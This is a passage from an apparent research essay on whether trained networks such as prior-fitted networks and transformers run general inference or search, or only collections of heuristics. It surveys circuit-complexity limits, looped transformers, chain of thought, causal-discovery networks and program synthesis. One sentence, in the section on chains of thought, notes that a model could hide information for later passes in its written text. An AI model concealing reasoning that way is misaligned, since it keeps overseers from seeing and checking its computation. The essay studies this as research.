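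McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one shared by the sets from all the circles. Their theorem gives a number of randomly chosen circles that is enough to give the right answer a clear lead over every wrong one. For a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the number of circles, five circles are enough for 59 numbers and 11 for 59,000.

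This closely resembles the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3, which also narrow down the answer by range and remainder. A single circle, like a single arithmetic neuron, is an unreliable rule. But all the circles follow the same formula, so specifying another circle takes only about five bits, enough to choose one of 29 orders. Nobody has found such a formula for the 3,200 neurons in Llama 3, so on present evidence that collection takes longer to describe.

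In chess, one network seems to have learned something closer to search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that the network in the program Leela Chess Zero represents its own best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions. Heuristics could still decide its move in other positions, and representing one promising line of play is a weaker ability than comparing several.

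### Networks that train on nothing else

Arithmetic appears only incidentally in language models' training text, and getting a sum right barely affects their average loss. Training may therefore have put little pressure on them to replace rough rules with an exact method. A PFN, by contrast, trains only on inference, with a new dataset each time.

Concentrating training on one task doesn't guarantee that a network will learn an algorithm, though. OthelloGPT was trained only on Othello and still learned rules that are sometimes wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model after additional training on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each input from the model's internal vectors but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. Accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits, even when changes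 to the method improved the representation.

A simple calculation shows how unlimited data changes the balance. Suppose that each rule takes 30 bits and that the *m*-th most useful rule lowers the loss by 0.1/*m*² bits per dataset. After *m* rules, the remaining error is about 0.1/*m* bits per dataset, so the total cost over *n* datasets is

$$30m + \frac{0.1\,n}{m}$$

With ten million datasets, the best collection has about 183 rules and takes about 11,000 bits to encode, counting both the rules and the remaining error. With a billion, it has about 1,800 rules and takes about 110,000 bits. An exact algorithm has no remaining error, so its total is just its own length. An ideal compressor would therefore choose an exact algorithm over the rules if it were shorter than 11,000 bits in the first case or 110,000 in the second. But if no exact algorithm fits in the network, more data only justifies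 adding more rules.

One way to find out what PFNs do is to limit how many different rules they can store. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) compares three small PFNs: one with six separate layers, one with a single layer, and one that applies a single layer up to six times. It reports that the repeated layer did almost as well as the six separate ones and that the single layer did clearly worse. In *LoopICL*, Balef and Eggensperger (2026) tested a repeated block on a larger scale. Their network performs about as well as TabICLv2 with nearly 90% fewer weights and the same amount of computation.

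If PFNs relied on a different set of rules in every layer, forcing the layers to share weights should have hurt their performance badly. These results suggest that much of their computation repeats a similar step. They don't show that the step is exact or general, since one block can contain many rules. In an early comparison, Balef and Eggensperger found that a version with six separate blocks had a lower loss on simulated datasets from the training prior, while the repeated block did better on other benchmark datasets. The six-block version may have used some of its extra weights for rules that suit only the training prior.

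### Telling a collection from a procedure

Probes are the easiest test to run, but they give the weakest evidence. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave a PFN tables in which the target was *ab* + *c*. A linear probe could read the product *ab* from the middle layers, but the signal faded in later layers. We would expect this pattern if the network calculated the answer step by step, but they did not change the internal product to see whether the answer changed with it. A powerful probe can also compute a quantity that the network itself has not computed. Sharma and colleagues predicted a wave's frequency from an untrained PFN with an *R*² of at least 0.99 using a nonlinear probe, compared with 0.18 using a linear one.

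Switching off a component shows whether the network needs it, but not what it computes. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention operation. When the target was *ab* + *c*, the most important head was in the first of 18 layers. When the target was the square of a sum of 50 inputs, the most important head was in the second-to-last layer. Special-purpose rules would produce this pattern, but so might a general procedure that needs different steps for different functions. The evidence is also thin, because the study used only two functions and a head in the first layer mattered almost as much for the squared sum.

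A general procedure should also work on longer inputs and in new formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether language models use the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. Success on longer inputs or new formats is evidence against narrow rules, but failure is ambiguous, since a model that fails on longer numbers may have a general method of addition but be unable to represent those numbers.

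Researchers can learn more by predicting where a suspected rule should fail. Biloš and colleagues changed datasets in ways that a sensible learner should ignore but that should make the rules they had attributed to three PFNs fail. For instance, they distorted the distances between rows to mislead TabICLv2, which behaves as if it compared each new row with class averages. Accuracy fell as they predicted. This is good evidence that the networks depend on something like those rules, although other computations may contribute.

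The most decisive tests compare two algorithms researchers have written out in full. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change their sum, but the formulas for the Clock and the Pizza predict different sensitivities to small changes in the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity between a network's sensitivities to *a* and to *b*, and found 99% for their typical Pizza network and 33% for their typical Clock network. This test only works for algorithms someone has already thought of. Only about 34% of their one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. The rest, including some with perfect accuracy, used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks use for future study.

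## What a fixed number of layers can compute

According to premise 4, a network of fixed depth can run the inference procedure in one forward pass. This is doubtful for procedures with many consecutive steps, because an ordinary forward pass contains no loops. Hülskamp and colleagues ran each MCMC chain for 60,000 steps to compute their reference posteriors. A feedforward network would need a separate layer for each step. The diet networks of Parnell and colleagues have eight layers of about 2.2 million weights each. At that size, 60,000 layers would have about 130 billion weights.

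Training makes long loops even harder. Gradient descent adjusts each layer separately, so when one layer learns a useful step, the next has to learn it independently. A penalty on running time would only discourage long computations, whereas a fixed depth rules them out unless the network can do the work in a few parallel rounds.

### Threshold circuits

As *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains, a circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another rather than in parallel. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least *k* of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the size of the input.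 Counting, adding, multiplying and dividing are all in TC⁰, so Laplace's rule is too.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its internal numbers grows at most logarithmically with input length. Logarithmic precision is enough for a number to identify any position in the input. Real transformers are more limited because their numbers use a fixed 16 or 32 bits.

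The theorem itself doesn't depend on any conjecture, but most of its consequences do. For many problems that seem too hard for TC⁰, nobody has proved that they are outside it. Researchers can only show that if TC⁰ contained the problem, it would also contain a much larger class:

| If a fixed-depth transformer can always | then TC⁰ contains every problem that |
|---|---|
| combine a list of permutations of five objects | circuits of two-input gates solve in logarithmic depth |
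| tell whether a path links two points in a network | a program solves with logarithmic memory |
| decide whether a set of if-then rules is consistent | a program solves in polynomial time |
| decide whether a logical formula has a solution | has solutions a program can check in polynomial time |

Most complexity theorists think that TC⁰ contains none of these classes. Merrill and Sabharwal also cite a proof that the permanent, from the fingerprint example, is outside a somewhat more restricted version of TC⁰. They stress that their results concern exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs. A PFN only has to approximate the posterior, for datasets up to some maximum size.

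These limits apply to general inference even when it involves no search, as noise-free parities show. Suppose the example strings are 11000, 01100 and 00110. Each has two ones, so we can read it as a link between two positions: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. These links form a path from 1 to 4, so the strings add up to 10010 modulo 2, and the data determine that string's label. No path leads to position 5, so the forecast for 10001 is one half. A network that returned the exact posterior for every such dataset would therefore solve the path problem in the table. If the usual conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for datasets of every size, although Gaussian elimination does it easily.

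### Width instead of depth

A network can sometimes avoid consecutive steps by doing more work side by side. In the earlier three-bit puzzle, the strings 110 and 011 both have the label 1, and the task is to predict the label of 100. There are eight possible secrets, written here with a 1 at each secret position:

| Secret | Label of 110 | Label of 011 | Fits the data | Label of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
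| 000 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 |

The rows don't depend on each other, so a network with a separate group of units for each secret could fill in all the rows at once, then average the last column over the secrets that fit. This is hypothesis search in the strict sense, and it takes only a few layers. With noisy labels, the network would weight the rows instead of excluding some. But each additional bit in the secret doubles the number of groups, so a 20-bit secret requires 1,048,576 groups and a 100-bit secret requires about 10³⁰.

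Smaller increases in width don't remove the limit. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. They also trained transformers to combine lists of permutations, drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects, and to output the combined permutation so far after each item. Doubling the list length that a network could handle took about five more layers, whereas doubling the network's width let it handle only about seven more items. By their fitted formulas, a list of 300 permutations takes 24 layers at a width of 512, while a network with six layers would need a width of about 200 trillion.

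A few layers can handle many permutations on this task because a network can merge neighboring ones in pairs. Eight permutations become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar method to find paths in graphs, where each round doubles the path length covered. Their construction needs 32 layers for a graph of 128 points. It also needs a great deal of width, with 128³ (about two million) extra positions in the input to hold intermediate results.

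Merging is efficient when the combined effect of two steps has a short description. Two permutations always combine into one of the same 60. An MCMC step is also a function from the current hypothesis to the next if its random numbers are fixed in advance. But merging two MCMC steps directly would require recording where every possible hypothesis ends up, which is impractical even for causal graphs on ten variables. So merging steps this way doesn't fit a long chain into a few layers.

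### Gradient steps across layers

Researchers have mostly used linear regression to study whether trained networks use their layers as the steps of an algorithm. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out weights that make a simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. They then trained such a layer on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions, and it learned essentially the same weights. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps and closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers.

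In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that the best single layer performs one step of gradient descent, rescaled to suit the distribution of the inputs. For deeper networks, they proved only that the training gradient is zero at some settings of the weights where each layer performs one such step.

Later experiments with full transformers changed the picture. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the predictions available after each layer with the successive steps of known algorithms. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate *M* of the inverse of a matrix *S* computed from the inputs:

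$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

In one dimension, each iteration of Newton's method squares the relative error 1 − *MS*. If the error starts at 0.9, seven iterations reduce it to 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in a million. Gradient descent that removes 10% of the error per step needs 128 steps to reach the same error. At three iterations per layer, Newton's method needs two or three layers.

Newton's method is even less like hypothesis search than gradient descent, because it calculates an inverse instead of scoring candidate solutions. However, the evidence that transformers use it comes from matching predictions, and Fu and colleagues mention that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. Which algorithm a transformer learns may also depend on its architecture. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites results in which simplified transformers learn rescaled gradient descent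 and others in which a transformer with several attention heads learns ridge regression.

### Searching a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on a task that people normally solve by search. The network receives a list of arrows between points, a start and a goal, and has to output the next point on a path to the goal. In randomly drawn graphs, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore built a training set in which all lookahead distances were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. After 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect.

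Researchers studied how a trained network worked by changing individual attention weights and parts of the input and tracing which changes affected its answer. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it. In each layer, attention selects a point already in that set and merges in the set stored for the selected point. If the sets initially cover one step, they can cover eight after three rounds of merging. The researchers found this path-merging algorithm in almost all the examples they examined, but not in an untrained network.

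This is graph search, but it fits the stricter definition of hypothesis search poorly, because the network builds up facts about which points are connected without listing or scoring complete routes. Belief propagation is somewhat similar in that it builds up probabilities from local messages.

With eight layers and the same width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 points, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to find the correct one. Depth alone can't explain these failures, because eight layers are enough for eight rounds of doubling, which could cover 256 steps.

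### Training data beyond a network's depth

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) gives one reason why this happens. The task is to decide whether a path joins each pair of points in a graph. In the simplified transformer the paper analyzes, each layer can triple the path length covered, because attention multiplies three copies of the current table of connections. A network with *L* layers can therefore handle every graph in which connected points are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. The paper also proves that this limit is exact if the weights are nonnegative.

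Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, the most that two layers can handle, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of depth. The networks relied on a heuristic that predicts two points are connected if both have many links.

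The analysis of the simplified network shows where this heuristic comes from. The exact algorithm cannot detect a connection between points more than nine steps apart, so training on such pairs strengthens the heuristic. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the heuristic, because it predicts connections that don't exist. After graphs that exceeded the limit were removed from the training data, the ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains correctly. In the simplified network, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. When trained only on graphs well within the limit, the network didn't learn to cover the longer distances it had the depth for.

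This could matter for PFNs, whose simulators usually draw datasets from a prior without checking how many steps exact inference would take. If the result carries over to PFNs, training on datasets that need more steps than the network's depth allows would strengthen heuristics, and the network would also apply them to datasets it could have handled exactly. Removing the datasets that need too many steps would change the prior, so the network would learn the posterior for a different problem.

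### Loops and chains of thought

All these limits apply to a single pass through a stack of separate layers. A looped transformer instead applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps without more weights. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the depth of the equivalent circuit grows in proportion to the number of loops. Looping also makes the compression argument viable again, because a network can now represent an algorithm that has a short program with few weights. LoopICL, the PFN with a repeated block, already has this design.

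So far, looping has had mixed effects on performance. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and an ordinary 24-layer network. The looped network scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the loops compute when a network combines a list of permutations. Ordinary transformers learn to merge items in parallel on such tasks, but looped ones worked through the list in order. They processed one item per loop when training allowed as many loops as there were items, and four per loop when it allowed a quarter as many. Extra loops could also improve a trained network's accuracy. On lists of 32 permutations of four objects, one group of networks had an accuracy of 69% after eight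 loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. The networks had learned a step-by-step procedure, but the task did not require search.

A chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate results before answering, has a similar effect, because each new pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. The chain has to be long enough, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, according to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026).

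Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) prove in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that the best one-layer network of a simplified kind can take only one gradient step toward the hidden weights of a linear regression. With 20 noise-free examples in ten dimensions, the data determine the weights completely, but their formula for this step implies an average squared error 35% as large as that from always guessing zero. If the network writes down each estimate and reads it again, it can take many steps and recover the weights almost exactly. However, the researchers chose this algorithm and trained the network on worked examples of it. Saparov and colleagues also let their networks write out a graph search step by step. This required fewer layers, but the networks still had difficulty learning to search larger graphs.

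Ordinary software around a network can also supply the loop by calling the network repeatedly and storing the results. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes optimizers inside one forward pass from those that form across several linked passes. It notes that a model could hide information for later passes in the text it writes, so a chain of thought might not reveal everything the system is computing.

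### Where search remains possible

For a PFN that answers in one pass, depth matters little if the exact procedure can be done in a few parallel steps, as it can for coins and well-behaved linear regressions. The network can also search a short list of hypotheses by scoring them all in parallel. A fixed number of layers favors shallow rules when the list is too long to score this way and the known methods take many consecutive steps. Adding layers then improves the approximation, but the improvement may come from a larger set of heuristics.

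The same limit is much weaker for a system that can use many passes. For noisy parities with 20 positions, checking one secret against 100 examples requires only computing parities and counting disagreements, both of which are in TC⁰. A shallow network could therefore score one secret per pass and, with somewhere to record the results, search all 1,048,576 secrets across many passes, although no single pass would perform a search.

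## Causal discovery as a test

According to premise 5, when the hypotheses form a combinatorial space, the general inference procedure is a search through them. Causal graphs are a good test case because researchers have long inferred them by search and now also train networks to infer them in one pass.

### Counting causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B while every other variable stays fixed. Most methods assume that the graph is acyclic, so no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Every acyclic graph has at least one variable with no incoming arrows, and counting the ways to choose such variables gives the number of graphs on *n* variables:

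$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, a_{n-k}, \qquad a_0 = 1$$

The alternating signs correct for double counting. For four variables, the sum is 800 − 288 + 32 − 1 = 543. For ten variables, the formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸, the four billion billion graphs already mentioned, and for 30 it gives about 10¹⁵⁸.

Causal discovery is the task of inferring a causal graph from a table with a column for each variable and a row for each observation. Often the data can't determine which graph is correct. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two correlated variables, where observation alone generally can't distinguish A → B from B → A. Suppose A follows a standard normal distribution and B is 0.6 times A plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then A is also 0.6 times B plus noise of the same size, so both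 graphs fit equally well. If the two graphs were equally likely beforehand, the correct posterior probability of each remains one half, however much data arrives.

Assumptions about the noise can sometimes identify which variable is the cause. Suppose A and the noise are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B is their sum. In the forward direction, the noise has the same distribution whatever A is. In the backward direction, the uncertainty about A depends on B, since B = 0 and B = 2 determine A, while B = 1 leaves both values equally likely. If we assume that the noise is independent of the cause, we can conclude that A causes B. This local statistical rule needs data on only one pair of variables and no search over graphs.

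### What a search would look like

Many classical methods give each graph *G* a score such as

$$s(G, D) = \log p(D \mid G) - \lambda |G|$$

where |*G*| is the number of arrows and λ is the penalty for each one. They then look for the graph with the highest score. A simple greedy search changes one arrow at a time and keeps the change that helps most. With ten variables there are only 90 possible arrows to consider at each step, but the search can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves. Another approach, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes links where statistical tests find that two variables are independent, or become independent once others are known.

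If a network learned to search through whole graphs, its arrows should fit together even where the evidence about single pairs is ambiguous, and more steps should improve its answers. It should do worse on larger graphs unless it gets more steps. A network that learned local rules should do better on larger graphs of a familiar kind, since each judgment uses only a few variables, but its arrows should sometimes be incompatible with each other.

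### A probability for every arrow

Early networks for causal discovery handled only special cases, such as two variables. Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, trained a network called AVICI on graphs with 2 to 50 variables. It has eight layers and 4.2 million weights. In each layer, attention first mixes information between the variables within an observation, then between the observations of each variable. After the last layer, the network condenses the observations into two vectors per variable, **u** for its role as a cause and **v** for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from *i* to *j* is

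$$\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\tau\, \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j + b)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets τ and *b*. One pass takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

Lorch and colleagues trained three copies of the network, each on a different simulator. One simulator used linear mechanisms, another used smooth nonlinear functions, and the third imitated the activity of genes that regulate each other. They tested the networks on 30 variables and 1,000 observations, with kinds of graphs, mechanisms and noise that differed from those in training. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. In the rows with interventions, half the observations came from experiments that set one variable's value.

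| Data | Best existing method | AVICI |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, observations only | 0.548 | 0.672 |
| Linear, with interventions | 0.736 | 0.819 |
| Nonlinear, observations only | 0.476 | 0.618 |
| Nonlinear, with interventions | 0.409 | 0.707 |
| Genes, observations only | 0.078 | 0.000 |
| Genes, with interventions | 0.092 | 0.338 |

So a single pass can beat programs that search explicitly, at least on simulated data that resemble the training data. This doesn't show that the network searches better, because the classical methods also rely on assumptions about mechanisms and noise that may not suit the data, while AVICI learned its assumptions from simulations.

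AVICI's accuracy fell smoothly as the number of variables grew, even beyond the 50 it had trained on. Going from 50 variables to 100 multiplies the number of possible graphs by about 10¹²⁰⁶, but the number of pairs of variables only by about four. We would expect local rules to produce a gradual decline, but an efficient search could also produce one, since a greedy search visits only a tiny fraction of the graphs.

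Adding layers also improved accuracy. In the nonlinear case, a summary score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.635 with one layer to 0.825 with two, 0.937 with four and 0.972 with eight. A search would benefit from the extra steps, but each added layer also brings new weights that could store more rules. Applying the same layer more times than in training would better separate the two explanations.

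One result on gene data suggests that AVICI uses local rules. It sometimes did better on graphs taken from real bacteria and yeast than on graphs like those in training. Lorch and colleagues explain that AVICI is better at predicting arrows next to variables with many connections, and that such variables are common in the real networks. But those arrows might also be easier for an exact method to predict.

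All of AVICI's predicted graphs were acyclic in the linear and nonlinear cases. This is weak evidence that the network considers whole graphs, because training explicitly penalized cycles and a network can easily avoid them without search. If each variable gets a number and arrows only go from lower numbers to higher ones, no cycle can form. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its network, which predicts the linked pairs and a score for each variable's place in the order.

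### Arrows that depend on each other

AVICI outputs a separate probability for each arrow, so it cannot represent that two arrows go together or exclude each other. In the example with normal noise, the correct posterior is one half for A → B and one half for B → A. AVICI can do no better than give each arrow a probability of 0.5. If the two arrows are drawn independently with these probabilities, exactly one appears only half the time. A quarter of the draws have no arrow, and a quarter have both, which is a cycle. The log loss is 2 bits instead of 1, and more training cannot remove the difference.

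*Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions* (2025) points out that ruling out cycles is enough to make arrows depend on each other, even before any data arrive. With two variables, there are three acyclic graphs, so a uniform prior gives each of the two possible arrows a probability of one third. If the arrows were independent, both would appear together one time in nine, but an acyclic graph cannot contain both.

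*A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Ashman and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to avoid this problem. The CSIvA network predicts arrows one after another, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. But it can still produce cycles, and listing the variables in a different order can change its answer. Dhir and colleagues' own network gives a distribution over orders of the variables and over the arrows that each order allows, so every graph sampled from it is acyclic. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) also replaces independent arrows with a joint distribution.

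Another option is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object such as a graph piece by piece. Training makes the probability of sampling each finished graph proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Jain and colleagues write that training replaces the computationally intensive search normally done by MCMC. A trained sampler can then produce a coherent graph in one short series of additions, without comparing it with other complete graphs.

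A network that outputs a separate probability for each arrow could still be searching internally. The correct probability of an arrow is the sum of the probabilities of all the graphs that contain it, so the network could weigh whole graphs and output only the totals. But these separate probabilities don't show whether the arrows were chosen together, which would be the best evidence of search.

### Assumptions in the training data

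A trained network needs assumptions to tell A → B from B → A. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) shows that these assumptions come from the training data. The researchers trained CSIvA on two-variable graphs, typically using 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 observations each. They rescaled all the variables to the same variance because in many simulations variance grows along the arrows, which reveals their direction.

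When the test data had the same kind of mechanism and noise as the training data, most of the networks made about as few errors as algorithms designed for that case. The networks failed to generalize to kinds of mechanisms or noise absent from training. Training on a mixture of several kinds greatly improved generalization. Montagna and colleagues conclude that the training distribution acts as a prior, and that learning from examples does not escape the theoretical limits on what data can reveal. An earlier paper on two-variable graphs had suggested that it might escape them.

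The failures look like those of narrow statistical rules, but a perfect search would also fail on mechanisms outside its prior. Distinguishing the two would require computing the exact posterior under the training prior for the unfamiliar datasets and checking whether the network makes the same mistakes. The tests also allow only two possible graphs, which leaves almost nothing to search, so the results show which assumptions a network needs but little about how it would handle a large space of graphs.

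### Removing one variable at a time

*DAG-FM* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) divides the problem between two networks and a programmed loop. One network looks for a leaf, a variable that has no effect on any of the others. The second network picks out that leaf's direct causes. The loop then draws an arrow from each cause to the leaf, removes the leaf from the table and starts again with the remaining variables. No cycle can form, because arrows into a leaf come only from variables that are still in the table.

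For 20 variables, the program chooses the first leaf from 20 candidates, the second from 19 and so on, which makes 210 candidates in total. It also considers 190 possible arrows. There are about 2 × 10⁷² acyclic graphs on 20 variables, and the program never scores a complete one. This is a problem for premise 5, because the structure of the space makes a search through whole hypotheses unnecessary, as it does in belief propagation. However, DAG-FM returns a single graph, whereas the premise concerns the full posterior. The program also never revises a choice, so if it picked a correct leaf 98% of the time, it would get all 20 right only about 67% of the time.

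On simulated datasets with 20 variables and a mixture of mechanisms, DAG-FM had an F1 score of 0.67. The best of four other amortized networks scored 0.57, AVICI scored 0.37, and the greedy search GES scored 0.48. DAG-FM had an advantage because these datasets came from the same prior as its training data. On a real dataset of 11 proteins, it scored 0.42, the same as one of the classical methods.

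Chen and colleagues then changed the test data in four ways:

- The graphs were made of communities of variables, a type missing from training.
- The mechanisms had a new form, in which a nonlinear function distorts a signal whose noise level also varies.
- The noise came from two new distributions.
- The new mechanisms were mixed with familiar ones in the same dataset.

DAG-FM did better than the other amortized networks in all four tests. Local rules about noise should still work when the graph changes, because the relationship between a cause and its effect stays the same. A search should also still work, unless it had learned a strong prior against the new graphs. New mechanisms and noise should hurt both. The tests therefore show that DAG-FM is fairly robust, but they don't show what its networks compute.

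The results on validity and size don't settle the question either. The loop guarantees valid graphs whatever the networks do. DAG-FM trained on at most 100 variables but can process 1,000, and at almost every size tested it was more precise than the two other networks that could handle large tables. But the loop also provides more rounds of computation for larger graphs, which would help local rules as well as search.

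Its design also resembles a collection of special-purpose rules. The leaf network has separate output units for different families of mechanisms, and a router picks one for each variable. When Chen and colleagues used one unit at a time, each did best on its own family.

### Search outside the network

*Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues, December 2025) uses a network only to score graphs. For a proposed graph, an existing PFN called TabPFN predicts each variable from its direct causes. The graph's score is the total log probability TabPFN gives to held-out data, minus a penalty for each arrow. A separate program, which starts afresh with every dataset, draws acyclic graphs from an adjustable distribution, scores them with TabPFN, and shifts the distribution toward those with higher scores.

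The scores have to be accurate because the true graph has to outscore many others. In a test with five variables, Sypniewski and colleagues compared the scores of all possible graphs. With 250 observations, scores from small networks fitted to the data ranked 55 wrong graphs above the correct one on average, while scores from the PFN ranked none above it. Scoring all 29,281 graphs takes only 80 predictions, because each variable has 16 possible sets of direct causes. With 30 variables, it would take about 16 billion predictions, so the program can make only some of them.

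On simulated graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, the inferred graph differed from the true graph by 1.4 arrows on average, compared with 17.3 and 18.4 for two standard methods. With 30 variables and 60 arrows, it differed by 17.5, compared with 38.9 and 59.8. The method did no better than those two on simulated gene data and came second on data from a real physical device. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's prior fits the artificial data better.

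This is hypothesis search, with explicit candidates and scores. It returns valid graphs and can take more steps on a difficult dataset, as we would expect of search. The PFN only has to predict one variable from a few others, which local rules might do well. The program does not compute a true posterior, though, because maximizing the average score pushes the distribution toward the single best graph. Sypniewski and colleagues did not test a one-pass network such as AVICI, so their results don't show whether explicit search is more accurate.

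A simplified transformer could run a search like this internally. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (October 2026) chose weights by hand so that such a transformer exactly performs one update of a known solver. The solver adjusts the strengths of all the arrows in one candidate graph at once, while a penalty pushes it away from cycles. For graphs of up to 32 variables, one update takes 18 layers, so 100 updates would take 1,800, though a looped network could reuse the same 18. AVICI has only eight layers, so it is unlikely to run many updates of this kind.

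Roy and Karmakar also trained ordinary attention networks to perform the update, but these networks did not do so reliably and did not transfer to larger graphs. Whether training can find weights like the hand-built ones is an open question.

### Nobody has looked for the search

No published study seems to have examined the internals of a network trained for causal discovery to see whether it searches. All the evidence about AVICI, CSIvA and DAG-FM comes from their designs and outputs.

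The closest studies examine TabPFN, which learned to predict missing values, not graphs. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a separate decoder to predict causal graphs from TabPFN's internal vectors. The decoder worked best with vectors from the middle layers, and worse when TabPFN's weights were random. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (November 2026) found that from the fourth layer on, TabPFN's attention to each variable reliably indicates whether that variable directly causes the target. Both findings suggest that TabPFN represents some causal relationships. However, neither study found competing graphs with scores, and local rules could produce the same signals.

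A chain of three variables would make a good first test. Suppose the data show that A and C are both linked to B and become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. If they are equally likely, the arrow from B to C has a probability of two thirds. Now suppose an experiment shows that A causes B. Only the first graph still fits, so the probability of B → C should rise to 1, even though the experiment by itself revealed nothing new about how B and C are related. A network that handles each pair separately would leave that probability at two thirds.

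Passing this test would show that the network combines evidence across arrows, but it could do this by passing messages between neighboring variables instead of comparing whole graphs. To detect a search, researchers would need an intervention like the one on the nine coin biases. If the network compares whole graphs, raising its internal score for one graph should raise the probabilities of all that graph's arrows together.

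## Program synthesis as a test

Premise 5 also covers hypotheses that are programs. Programs should suit search even better than causal graphs do, because running a program on an example immediately shows whether it fits. Researchers have built systems that search for programs, as well as networks that answer directly without finding a program first. One experiment trained the same network both ways.

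### Programs that fit a few examples

Program synthesis from examples means finding a program that turns each given input into the matching output. A well-known test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output grid related by the same unstated rule. The solver has to apply the rule to a new input grid and get every cell of the output right, usually within two tries. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions.

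In one simple puzzle of this kind, every colored cell moves one column to the right and turns green. With 0 for black and 3 for green, an example might be:

```
input     output
1 0 0     0 3 0
0 2 0     0 0 3
0 0 0     0 0 0
```
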